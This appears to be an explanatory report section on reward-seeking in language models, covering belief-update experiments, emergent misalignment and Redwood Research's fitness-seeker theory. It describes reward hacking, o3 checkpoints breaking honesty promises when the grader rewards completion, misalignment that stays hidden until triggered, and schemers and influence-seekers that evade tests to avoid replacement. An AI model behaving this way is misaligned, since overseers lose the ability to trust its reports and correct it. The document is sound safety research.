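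The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives an example from selective breeding. Farmers who wanted more eggs bred from whichever hens laid the most in a shared coop. This selected for laying more than the other hens, and the farmers got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

Cheating is also weak evidence of a model's goal. Turner points out that nearly all the known cases involve an unintended solution to the task, such as writing the expected answers into a program, which a model could do out of habit without caring about reward. Turner's test for caring about reward is whether a system reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In one Anthropic experiment, a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

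### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards one style of programming while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. They then gave both copies the same tasks and checked whether each used the style the grader rewards or the one the leadership prefers.

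The documents need to describe parties whose preferences conflict. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that the other parties shared it, so a model that switched styles might have been trying to please its users. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party every time on short programming tasks.

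They applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning and without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the versions increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

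| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues compare odds for programming styles because percentages can hide differences near 0 and 100. Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training (0.67 against 0.32) and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training (6.7 against 0.1).

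This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes about its own scoring rule. Consistent with this, researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and suppressing that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The evidence is limited because these versions of o3 had not been through the training meant to make a released model safe, and the tests were mostly about programming. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else. It is also unclear how far the results count against Turner. In one hand-picked example, a late version chose reward over the task by giving an even number when asked for an odd one, because it had seen that a grader rewarded even numbers.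 But Turner predicts only that ordinary training won't produce a system that makes this choice reliably, in many kinds of task, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after training it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, although the training had not covered those preferences.

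In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior far outside that task. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

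In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning similarly became more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those tasks. Changing the training instructions to permit the cheating, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this spread even though the model still learned to cheat. Cheating is then consistent with following the instructions, whereas a model that cheats when told not to is practising disobedience.

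Biology has a partial counterpart to this spreading. The yeast mutations that helped when nutrients were steadily supplied also made cells die sooner when they starved, because one gene can affect many traits. A network also shares weights between tasks. But biology has no counterpart to rewording the instructions. A mutation that disables a yeast cell's sensors has the same effect on starvation however it is described, whereas two models given differently worded instructions can receive the same reward for the same code and learn different things about how to behave.

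Højmark and colleagues note that models trained with inoculation can still generalise badly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can leave the bad behaviour in place but hidden until something in the prompt triggers it. Developers who test a model only on ordinary questions could then think they had removed the behaviour.

### Models that aim at being selected

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has turned these observations into a general prediction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from 2025, treats a network as a collection of computations that gain or lose influence over its behaviour. Those that lead to highly rewarded actions gain influence, much as alleles spread. Three kinds of motivation would do especially well:

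- A "fitness-seeker" aims at being selected, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- A "schemer" wants something else in the long run and tries to be selected so that it can get it.
- A patchwork of narrower drives happens to add up to high-scoring behaviour.

"Fitness" here means influence over the finished model's behaviour, not offspring. Human drives resemble the patchwork. The closest human equivalent of a fitness-seeker would be a man who donated to as many sperm banks as possible.

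The argument that training could favour fitness-seekers starts from flaws in the scoring. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's programming tasks have faulty tests that reject correct code. A motivation to write the code developers want would score 95 per cent, while a motivation to pass the tests could score 100 per cent. If each motivation's influence grew in proportion to its score, as an allele's share of a population grows with its fitness, the ratio of the second's influence to the first's would grow by a factor of 1/0.95 each round. If the second started with a hundredth of the first's influence, it would have about 1.7 times as much after 100 rounds. If the instructions said to pass the tests by any means, a motivation to follow instructions would score just as well as a motivation to pass the tests.

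That sum assumes that the model tries the exploit. Redwood's post acknowledges that many current models probably finish training without trying some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, so their habits stay closer to those they learned from text. An early penalty could also permanently stop a model from trying an exploit. The post therefore treats fitness as one important influence on motivations, alongside others such as simplicity.

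Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. A reward-seeker pursues a high score on its current task. An influence-seeker tries to become the system that the company ends up using, even if this means giving up reward now. In principle, developers could tell them apart with an "honest test", truthfully offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, revealing itself, but an influence-seeker would refuse so as not to be replaced. If developers kept training until no model failed the test, they might be left with influence-seekers, or with reward-seekers that had stopped believing the offer.

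By May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. The promise-breaking results fit that description better than the cheating rates do, because only the promise-breaking results show behaviour changing with beliefs about the grader. Neither shows a model trying to secure its own deployment.

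"AGI Ruin" predicts, as one part of its argument, that a system trained on an exact loss function will not go on to pursue it. A true fitness-seeker would be a counterexample, because training would have produced a mind that aims at its own selection criterion, which natural selection failed to do in humans. This should give developers little reassurance, because a model that pursues its score does what they want only where the score measures it.
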